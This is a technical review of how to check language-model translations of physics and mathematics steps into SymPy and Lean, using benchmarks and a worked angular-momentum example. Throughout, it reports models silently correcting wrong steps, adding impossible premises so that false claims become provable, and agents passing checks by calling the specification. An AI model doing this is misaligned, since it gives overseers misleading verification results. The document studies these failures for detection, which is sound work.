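∫ √(k² + m²a²) dη, with a = a_e/(1 − a_e H_I η),

taken from η = 0 to a complex point where the root vanishes. The script doesn't perform this integral. It starts from a formula for the result and takes the imaginary part. For k = 5, m = 1.5, a_e = 2 and H_I = 1, that formula gives −4 by hand, which is the solution's own value, whereas the output quoted under the script would be −2. Doing the integral by hand gives an imaginary part of size πm/(2H_I), or about 2.36, so neither value is right. A script that starts from a half-finished result can test only what comes after it.

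### Checks during generation

A program can also catch a wrong step while the model is still writing. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a system in which a fixed program picks finished equations out of the text and SymPy compares their two sides, at sampled values if they contain symbols. The outcome can be "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and only "fails" interrupts the model. After a "fails", the program deletes whatever came after the faulty step, adds a remark that the two sides differ, and lets the model continue.

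Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, not physics. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best of three open models. It rose from 45.2% to 48.2% and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the other two.

No language model writes the encoding here, so nothing in the pipeline can recognise the intended answer and substitute it. But the program also ignores the context of an equation. To avoid testing definitions and conditions, it skips equations with a lone symbol on one side and equations whose two sides contain different symbols. Going by these rules, it would skip E = mc², and also sin²x + cos²x = 1, where x appears only on the left. It would test

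p² + q² = 1 − 2pq,

which is correct for two probabilities that add up to 1. At p = q = 1 the sides are 2 and −1, so a check at that point would reject a correct step. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that a valid calculation from a mistaken premise can go undetected.

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the format of the solution. For each step, the model names an operation from a list of more than 120, its inputs, and the resulting value and unit. A program recomputes the result and keeps the step only if the value agrees to within one part in 100,000 and the units match. The format cannot express a step that needs an operation outside the list.

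A pass in this system means that the arithmetic and units are right, but the step can still be wrong. If a problem asks for the final kinetic energy and the model puts the initial velocity into ½mv², the value and the unit both pass. Zi and colleagues trained a second model to catch such mistakes, using 140,000 wrong steps that the program accepts.

### FaithformBench

The most detailed measurements of model-written translations concern Lean. Cornish and colleagues built *FaithformBench* from 1,179 solutions to mathematics problems that human experts had marked as free of errors. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. GPT-5.2 split the solutions into steps and listed the earlier steps that each one depends on. It then rewrote each step to contain a plausible mistake, which gave 12,784 pairs of a correct step and its altered version.

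Some alterations might leave a step true, but three language models judged an average of 97.8% of the alterations effective. Human annotators labelled 219 alterations and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgment on 95.9% of them.

Eight systems translated both steps of every pair into Lean. Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun are small models that their developers trained for this task. The other four are general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus. A further model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each translated statement and also its negation. From the results, Cornish and colleagues calculated three rates:

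- **False-negative rate:** the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refuted, which indicates error induction.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of altered steps whose translation the prover proved, which indicates silent correction.
- **Translation failure rate:** the share of all steps, correct and altered, for which the system produced no valid Lean statement.

Undecided cases and failed translations stay in the denominators. If the prover proves 20 of 100 altered steps, refutes 30 and can't decide the rest, the false-positive rate is 20%, even though 40% of the decided cases were silent corrections. The first two rates are therefore roughly lower bounds.

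All four specialised systems often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps but also had the highest false-positive rate. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is because developers train these systems to produce Lean statements that have proofs. The general-purpose models had lower false-positive rates, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better than Goedel on every dataset in a score combining the three rates.

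Part of that advantage may come from the instructions. The prompt for the general-purpose models forbids them to correct mathematical errors and includes an example in which the false sum 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365 is translated unchanged. The paper reports no such instruction for the specialised systems. A general-purpose model asked only to "check this step" may do worse.

Cornish and colleagues also repeated the test of the specialised systems with cruder errors. A program made these errors by changing a number, swapping an operator or inserting "not". The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of altered steps with a proof.

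| System | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

They attribute the rise to the fact that a more capable system detects crude errors more easily and therefore fixes more of them. Some of the rise may instead have occurred because the program occasionally turned one true statement into another, such as "17 is odd" into "13 is odd".

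The benchmark doesn't detect semantic drift in general. A stronger prover would settle more cases, which could raise the measured rates even if the translations stayed the same. Cornish and colleagues recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests, not as a certificate that a translator is reliable.

### Ways in which a model repairs a step

A translator can replace an incorrect result with the correct one. When Cornish and colleagues changed 2 × 54 = 108 to 2 × 54 = 118, StepFun wrote a theorem with 108. A related failure is to drop the calculation and keep only the result. Given a line segment whose length is 13 and a step that makes it 12, GPT-5.2 produced the theorem 12 = 12.

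With SymPy, the instructions to the TPBench agent make such a replacement easy to miss. Each script performs a calculation and prints the answer, but it doesn't have to include the result stated in the solution. The model has to compare the two formulas by reading them, and it may mistake similar formulas for identical ones. The erf example looks like a case of this, but one printed example doesn't show how often it happens.

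Repair can also happen because the software rejects the faithful version. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe a tool that translates students' proofs in linear algebra into Lean and reports which steps it could verify. Human evaluators compared the translations from 23 study sessions with what the students had written:

| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations | Share |
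|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

LeanSide was about eleven times as likely to change the meaning of an incorrect step as of a correct one, so a trial on correct proofs alone would have made it look much more reliable. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error that Lean doesn't allow, such as leaving out a transpose so that the matrix sizes didn't match. Lean rejected the statement, and the model revised it until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's error. The prompt had told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. Most of the remaining cases were vague or trivial steps that the model turned into stronger claims.

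Suppose a derivation takes the divergence of a scalar by mistake. If the software rejects the input, a model can make the script run by taking the gradient instead, which hides the mistake. The same could happen in SymPy, since the TPBench agent also rewrites scripts that stop with an error. That is an inference, because Gao and colleagues don't report how rewriting changed the scripts.

An added assumption can also make a false claim provable. In one altered step, the change from a purchase is wrongly given as the amount paid *plus* the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 put this equation among the premises of its theorem, so the conclusion followed immediately. Another false claim was that 3^(x+2) = 51 for a real number x with 3^x = 5 (the correct value is 45). Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and Lean can prove anything from an impossible premise.

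These examples are all documented for Lean, and the SymPy versions are inferred. If a derivation wrongly gives the total energy as E = K − V, where K is kinetic energy and V is potential energy, a script can define `E = K - V`, subtract `K - V` from `E`, and get 0 because it assumed the claim it was meant to check. A model could also declare a coordinate positive, which would let the false formula for the charged disc pass.

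Models also drop assumptions. The three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1 satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Herald kept only the condition abc = 1, and the prover refuted the resulting statement with the values 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes sum to −1. The same correct step would fail in a SymPy script that defined a, b and c only as plain symbols.

### What Lean verified in 200 physics problems

In *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026), language models and one physics expert translated 200 university-level physics problems and their solutions, mostly from quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, into Lean. Lean accepted all 200 proofs, but a language model used to check the formal statements rated only 72% of them as keeping the logical content of the originals.

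In more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs, a simpler object replaced the physical one. For example, one proof represented a quantum state |Ψ⟩, which is a vector, as a single complex number z, and Lean essentially verified that z times its conjugate is |z|². In about a quarter of all the proofs, an abstract argument replaced the calculation. A problem about the energy of a charge required an integral along a path, but the Lean proof put the physics into the premises and verified that x − 0 = x.

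About a third of the proofs reached the intended conclusion by different steps from those in the original derivation. That does no harm if only the conclusion matters, but it leaves the original steps unchecked. About a quarter of the proofs improved on the original by stating premises that the physicist had left out, for instance that a denominator isn't zero.

The original solutions were supposed to be correct, so *FormalScience* doesn't measure silent correction, but it does show that acceptance by Lean doesn't reliably indicate faithfulness. Without human help, Kimina produced statements that Lean accepted for 51.5% of the problems, but the judge found the logic preserved in only 10.5%. Lean accepted GPT-5.1's statements for 14.5% of the problems, and the judge found the logic preserved in 76.5%. A second, smaller judge model gave GPT-5.1 only 28%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than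 the percentages.

Meadows and colleagues blame much of the drift on Lean's mathematical library, which doesn't directly support vector calculus or the bra-ket notation of quantum mechanics. SymPy has bras, kets and operators, so a translator has less need to replace them, but it can still do so by mistake, for example by creating two operators as ordinary commuting symbols.

### How far the results for Lean carry over

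Some of the repairs depend on rules that are special to Lean. One altered step contained the false identity

1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)).

Qwen Plus declared n a natural number in Lean, where dividing natural numbers drops the fraction. Both sides of the false identity therefore became 0, and it could be proved. SymPy keeps fractions exact, so a check fails at n = 1, where the sides are 1/10 and 1/12. The impossible premise in Kimina's example would not make its false claim pass in SymPy either, because a script that substitutes 5 for 3^x in 3^(x+2) gets 45, not the claimed 51.

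Lean also has strict rules about what kind of object may go where, which pushed LeanSide to repair the missing transpose. A plain SymPy symbol has no rows or columns, so the script can contain `A*B` even if A and B stand for matrices whose sizes don't fit. No error message prompts the model to correct the student's mistake, so it can remain in the encoding. Silent correction of such errors is probably less common in a computer algebra system.

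The same tolerance makes misreadings harder to notice. In a problem about a matrix factorisation P = UΣV, some students didn't declare the sizes of the matrices, and LeanSide could then treat the letters as real numbers. In Lean the step might fail, and the student would see a warning. With plain SymPy symbols, the encoding would accept ΣUV in place of UΣV without any message. The single term in place of a sum and the derivative that turned into 0 = 0 also ran without an error. An agent that rewrites its script only after an error message would not revisit any of these misreadings.

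None of the six studies in this section reports how often a language model's SymPy or Mathematica encodings of physics steps are faithful. The TPBench results come closest, but they measure whether the agent chose a correct final answer. An agent can choose correctly even when some encodings are unfaithful, as long as they don't change which solution ranks first.

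## Testing a translation before trusting its verdict

Most of the faulty encodings described so far ran without an error message and returned a clear pass or fail. A translator who wants to rely on such a result has to test the encoding as well as the step. This takes several tests, because each one misses failures that another can catch. They can all be tried on a single step from quantum mechanics.

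### The square of angular momentum

A particle with position x and momentum p has angular momentum L = x × p. In classical mechanics, the square of L is

L² = x²p² − (x·p)².

In quantum mechanics, x and p don't commute, and the correct identity has an extra term:

L² = x²p² − (x·p)² + iħ x·p.

Suppose a quantum mechanics derivation leaves out the extra term, and the translator creates the components of x and p as plain SymPy symbols. Plain symbols commute, so both sides of the wrong step expand to the same polynomial and the check passes. The correct step leaves a remainder of −iħ x·p and fails. (The SymPy results here come from its documented rules, worked out by hand.)

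We can find out which version is right by applying both sides to the function x₁, the first coordinate. The operator p_k is −iħ times the derivative with respect to x_k. L₁ = x₂p₃ − x₃p₂ contains no derivative with respect to x₁, so it gives 0. L₂ turns x₁ into −iħx₃ and x₃ into iħx₁, so applying it twice gives ħ²x₁. L₃ contributes another ħ²x₁ in the same way.

On the right-hand side, x²p² gives 0 because the second derivatives of x₁ are zero. Since x·p turns x₁ into −iħx₁, the term −(x·p)² gives ħ²x₁, and iħ x·p also gives ħ²x₁.

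| Expression | Result on x₁ | Check with commuting symbols |
|---|---|---|
| L², computed from x × p | 2ħ²x₁ | |
| x²p² − (x·p)² | ħ²x₁ | passes |
| x²p² − (x·p)² + iħ x·p | 2ħ²x₁ | fails |

### Write out the meaning

Before typing any code, the translator should write down what the step claims. For the quantum version of L², that means:

- x_k multiplies a function by the kth coordinate, and p_k is −iħ ∂/∂x_k
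- there are three coordinates, and every dot product or square is a sum over all three
- in x²p² and x·p, the momentum acts first
- the two sides agree on every smooth function of x₁, x₂ and x₃

In a classical mechanics text, x and p are ordinary numbers and the shorter identity, L² = x²p² − (x·p)², is correct. Whether the equation is true therefore depends on the book it comes from.

Language models often don't notice when they lack this kind of context. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) collected 85 mathematical statements with Lean translations that are faithful under one reading of the surrounding text and unfaithful under another. When the context fixed the reading, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the translation correctly under both readings in 96.9% of cases. Without the context, it recognised in only 28.2% of cases that the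 question could not be decided. A model that receives only the equation for L² may likewise choose a reading without saying so.

Writing out the meaning of the notation exposes missing context and provides a reference for later tests. It doesn't catch typing mistakes or a misreading that the translator is sure of.

### Encode the claim, not a recomputation of it

The script should compute the left side from L = x × p and take the right side from the page. A script that only prints L² leaves the comparison to a reader, as the TPBench scripts did.

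A script that includes both sides of an identity may still be unable to fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), a paper on software testing, describes checks that relate two quantities produced by the same faulty component, so that a fault can change both together. This can happen with the classical identity for L². If the translator enters the momentum as 2mv instead of mv, the check still passes, because every term contains two factors of p and both sides become four times too large.

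Checking the output against a value from outside the script reveals the mistake. With m = 1, x = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0), L² should be 1, but the script gives 4. In the quantum case, the result 2ħ²x₁ can serve as the outside value, because its coefficient matches the textbook value l(l + 1)ħ² for l = 1, which doesn't depend on the script.

### Read the stored expression back

The translator should print what the program has stored and describe it in words. A small fragment is often more informative than the whole step. With plain symbols, SymPy stores `x1*p1 - p1*x1` as 0, which shows that `p1` isn't a momentum operator. The same error is hard to see in the expanded L², which is a long polynomial.

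Input can look the same as the notation on the page and still mean something else. In their early work on LaCASt, Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that Maple treats `n!!` as the factorial of n! instead of the usual double factorial, n(n − 2)(n − 4)…, so for n = 3 it returns 720 instead of 3. They also note that Maple stores `sin(Pi)+2-1` as 1, so the original expression can't be recovered from the stored result.

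Reading a translation back catches missing sums, lost assumptions and misread symbols, but readers miss some errors. Feng and colleagues also gave eight models 460 statements with their context and asked them to match each phrase with the corresponding Lean code and mark the defects. Astra judged whether a translation was faithful overall with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. When there were exactly two defects, it usually found only one.

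A translator who corrects one defect should therefore read the encoding again. A different reader would be better, because on average a model failed to find nearly two thirds of the defects in any of its three attempts.

### Translate back and compare

Round-trip translation automates part of this reading. A translator turns the code back into ordinary notation or words. Often, a second translation turns that result into code again so that it can be compared with the original.

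*Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings of Mathematical Formulae* (2021) describes translating formulas back and forth between LaTeX and Maple until the text stops changing. Most of the formulas tested stopped changing after one cycle in LaTeX and one and a half in Maple. This stability is weak evidence of a correct translation. Greiner-Petter and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical translator that swaps sine and cosine in both directions, so every formula comes back unchanged even if its translation was wrong.

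Their remedy is to translate a known identity and test whether it still holds. With the swap, the formula for sin(u + v) becomes

cos(u + v) = cos u sin v + sin u cos v,

which is false at u = v = 0, where the sides are 1 and 0. The choice of identity matters, since sin²u + cos²u = 1 stays true after the swap. Round trips can also raise false alarms. One correctly translated elliptic integral never settled, because Maple takes sin φ as its argument where the NIST library takes φ, and every cycle added more sines and inverse sines.

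Encoding L² = x²p² − (x·p)² with commuting symbols would also pass a round-trip check, because the code translates back into exactly the equation on the page. A translator who treated x and p as commuting the first time will probably do so again.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) reports a test of round-trip translation on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. They were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The paper's repair method raised this to 79% to 86% when the same model performed every step.

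A small language model then compared each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, it classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16.2% of the rules whose logical versions agreed, compared with 28.7% of the rest. One author also judged 25 translations without seeing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed the round trip, 1 was not fully faithful, compared with 3 of the 11 that had failed. Agreement is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but disagreement is only a reason to look more closely, since 8 of the 11 translations that failed were faithful. If both logical versions omit the same condition, comparing them doesn't reveal the omission.

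*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares several ways of detecting unfaithful translations of mathematical statements into Lean. Mohammad and Sheikh made most of the unfaithful translations by altering correct ones according to fixed rules. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, comparing a back-translation with the original caught 58.9% of them, a language model judge caught 63.3%, and the paper's own method caught 89.6%. That method derives statements that the original should imply, or that should imply the original, and tests whether the Lean version has the same relations to them.

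In physics, one such consequence is the value of L² on x₁. Testing consequences does not detect differences in convention that leave every tested consequence the same. For instance, p × x equals −x × p, so an encoding that defines L as p × x has the wrong sign for L but still gives the right value for everything that depends only on L².

### Put a known error into the step

A mutation test introduces a known error to find out whether the check fails. What the result means depends on where the error is introduced.

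To test the translator, we can change iħ x·p to 2iħ x·p in the text of the original step and give it the altered line without saying that it is wrong. If the new encoding passes the check, either the translator has repaired the error or the check can't detect it. Cornish and colleagues used this method to show that models silently correct errors in Lean translations.

Altering the script tests only the checker, not the translation. Suppose the page omits the term iħ x·p, and a language model restores it in the script to match the textbook identity. If someone then introduces errors into the script, the check will correctly fail each time, even though the wrong step on the page has passed.

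*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports a test of whether altering a requirement changes its formal translation. For 249 of 256 alterations (97.3%), a solver could distinguish the new formal statement from the original one. This doesn't show that the new statements are faithful, because a translator that produced a different formula every time would score 100%. The test therefore also needs a repeat translation of the unaltered text as a control.

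Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, instead altered the programs being checked. Their tool makes 40 kinds of change to programs in Dafny, a language in which a program comes with a formal specification, and tests whether the specification detects them. They ran it on 794 programs, examined some of the undetected changes by hand, and found five specifications that were too weak. This helps find checks that can't fail, but it doesn't test a translation from the original text.

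The results for a correct step and its altered version are more informative together. Cornish and colleagues distinguish these combinations, setting aside undecided cases:

| Correct step | Altered step | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | both encodings may be faithful |
| passes | passes | the translator repaired the error, or the check can't detect it |
| fails | fails | the translator can't handle this kind of step |
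| fails | passes | the encodings reverse which step is true |

The last combination was very rare in their Lean experiments, but commuting symbols produce it for L².

A mutation has to resemble mistakes that are likely with the notation. Changing the minus sign before (x·p)² makes even the commuting encoding fail, so it reveals nothing about operator order. Changing x²p² to p²x² is much more useful. Applied to x₁, x²p² gives 0 and p²x² gives −10ħ²x₁, so they are different operators. With commuting symbols, however, x²p² − (x·p)² passes the check with either order. At most one version can be right, so the translator learns that the check ignores order without having to know which version is correct.

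Mutations also reveal weak test functions. Changing x²p² to 7x²p² in the correct identity makes it fail on x₁² but not on x₁, because p²x₁ is 0. Testing on x₁/r, where r is the distance from the origin, misses the lost term, because x·p gives 0 on x₁/r and both right-hand sides in the table therefore give the correct value, 2ħ²x₁/r. This function is still a natural choice, since angular momentum depends only on how a function varies with direction. Testing on an undefined function ψ(x₁, x₂, x₃) catches both errors.

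Simplifying the geometry can also hide the error. In d dimensions the extra term is (d − 2)iħ x·p, which vanishes for a particle in a plane, so x²p² − (x·p)² is correct there.

Some alterations leave the step true. Replacing x × p with p × x only reverses the sign of L, so the identity for L² still holds and should pass. The translator should confirm by hand that an altered step is false before counting its pass as a failure of the test.

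Mutation testing isn't yet routine, even among programmers. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites interviews with 30 practitioners, of whom 7 said they used it to check that a test property was real and 8 said they looked at examples.

### Encode the step a second time

A second encoding can catch a mistake in the first if it doesn't repeat the mistake. Whoever writes the second encoding should work from the page without seeing the existing script, and preferably use a different method.

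If the existing script applies derivatives to ψ, the new one can use only the rule p_k x_j = x_j p_k − iħδ_jk to move every momentum to the right. Written with indices, L² is x_j p_k x_j p_k − x_j p_k x_k p_j, and the rule gives

x_j p_k x_j p_k = x²p² − iħ x·p,
x_j p_k x_k p_j = (x·p)² − 2iħ x·p.

Subtracting gives the correct identity. The term −2iħ x·p depends on δ_kk = 3. A translator who enters `KroneckerDelta(k, k)`, which SymPy evaluates as 1, loses this term and gets −iħ x·p in the final result instead of +iħ x·p. The script with derivatives contains no delta, so the two results disagree, which reveals the mistake.

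The system in *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) encodes each reasoning step twice in Prolog, a logic programming language. One encoding translates the step directly, and the other translates a stricter restatement meant to expose hidden assumptions. If the encodings differ greatly, or if a failure disappears after a harmless rewriting, the system attributes the problem to the translation instead of the reasoning.

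The researchers tested SymDiag on 240 hand-audited solutions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It distinguished sound reasoning from faulty reasoning with an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It outperformed the alternatives they tried, and removing either encoding lowered its score.

Over three rounds of automatic correction, the share of cases that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%, and translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero. But Cui and colleagues count only Prolog syntax errors as translation errors here, so the drop means that the programs ran but doesn't show that the encodings were faithful. Some of the extra passes could be silent corrections.

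SymDiag accepts a solution if all its steps pass in at least one approved encoding. This protects correct steps from a bad translation, but it gives a wrong step two chances to pass. The shorter identity for L² passes with commuting symbols and fails with operators. SymDiag's rule would accept this step unless the system had detected the difference between the encodings beforehand. To catch errors, it is safer to require both encodings to pass and to have someone investigate any disagreement.

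The main objection is that the same model, GPTOSS-120B, writes both encodings. If it mistakes p for a number in one, it may well do so in the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

Using several models can help less than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These results are for law questions, so they only suggest what might happen with physics encodings.

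The encodings may also not be separate. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a formal specification of eligibility rules in Dafny and another writes a program that should satisfy it. The program can pass by calling the specification instead of implementing the rules. The researchers search for such calls and exclude those cases from their main result. They also run mutation tests on the specifications that the agents agree on.

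A physics translator can do the same by looking for shared code and giving both encoders altered steps. If both accept an altered step, the second encoding adds no protection against that error.

### Record what the check covered

The entry for L² might read: "The symbols are operators in three dimensions, with p_k = −iħ∂/∂x_k. Applying both sides to an undefined function ψ and subtracting gives 0. The check fails if x²p² is changed to p²x² or if the iħ x·p term is missing. Reordering with the commutation rule gives the same result." The entry should come with the original line from the page, both scripts and the software version, and an undecided result should have its own label.

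Test values belong in the record as well. Greiner-Petter and colleagues checked a formula for the parabolic cylinder function at four complex numbers. At 1 + i and 1 − i, the two sides agreed to within about 10⁻⁹. At −1 + i and −1 − i, they differed by more than 2, because Maple used the wrong branch for that region. If the test had stopped after the first pair, recording only "passed numerically" would have hidden this error.

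Abandoned scripts are worth keeping too. If a translator revised the encoding five times before it passed, a reader can use them to check whether any revision removed an error that was in the original step.

### Work out what a pass is worth

Mutation tests on original steps provide an estimate of how often wrong steps pass. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a step is wrong even though it passed:

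P(wrong | pass) = P(wrong) P(pass | wrong) / [P(wrong) P(pass | wrong) + P(correct) P(pass | correct)].

If 20% of 1,000 steps are wrong and correct steps pass 95% of the time, 760 of the 800 correct steps would pass. These rates are hypothetical.

| Wrong steps that pass | Passes among 200 wrong steps | Chance that a passed step is wrong | Chance that a failed step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2.6% | 82% |
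| 50% | 100 | 11.6% | 71% |
| 95% | 190 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, wrong steps pass as often as correct ones, so a step that passes is just as likely to be wrong as one that nobody has checked.

By the same calculation, a second encoding can make an accepted step less likely to be wrong. Suppose each encoding passes half of the wrong steps and 95% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent and a step must pass both, the chance that an accepted step is wrong falls from 11.6% to 6.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 11.6%. Accepting a step that passes either encoding raises the chance to 15.8%, even if their mistakes are independent.

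### Estimate the rate for each kind of notation

An average over different kinds of notation can be badly misleading. Suppose a translator is tested on 900 wrong steps in ordinary algebra, of which 5% pass, and on 100 wrong operator steps, of which 95% pass because the translator uses commuting symbols. Overall, 14% of the wrong steps pass. With the other rates as before, a passed step would appear to have a 3.6% chance of being wrong. The correct figure is 1.3% for the algebra and 20% for the operators, so the average would give false confidence in the operator steps, which most need checking.

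Greiner-Petter and colleagues report that LaCASt translated a much smaller share of the whole NIST library than of a hand-picked part of it. Mohammad and Sheikh found that back-translation caught 66% of errors in quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") but only 40% of errors in which a mathematical object had the wrong type. Their own method caught 94% and 66%, respectively.

A translator should therefore run separate tests for steps with summed indices, operators, delta functions, special functions and unstated assumptions, and count how many altered steps of each kind pass. If none of 20 altered operator steps passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). With 60 altered steps and no passes, the bound is about 5%. These bounds apply only to errors like the ones tested, so testing 60 changed signs doesn't show whether the encoding keeps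 operators in order.
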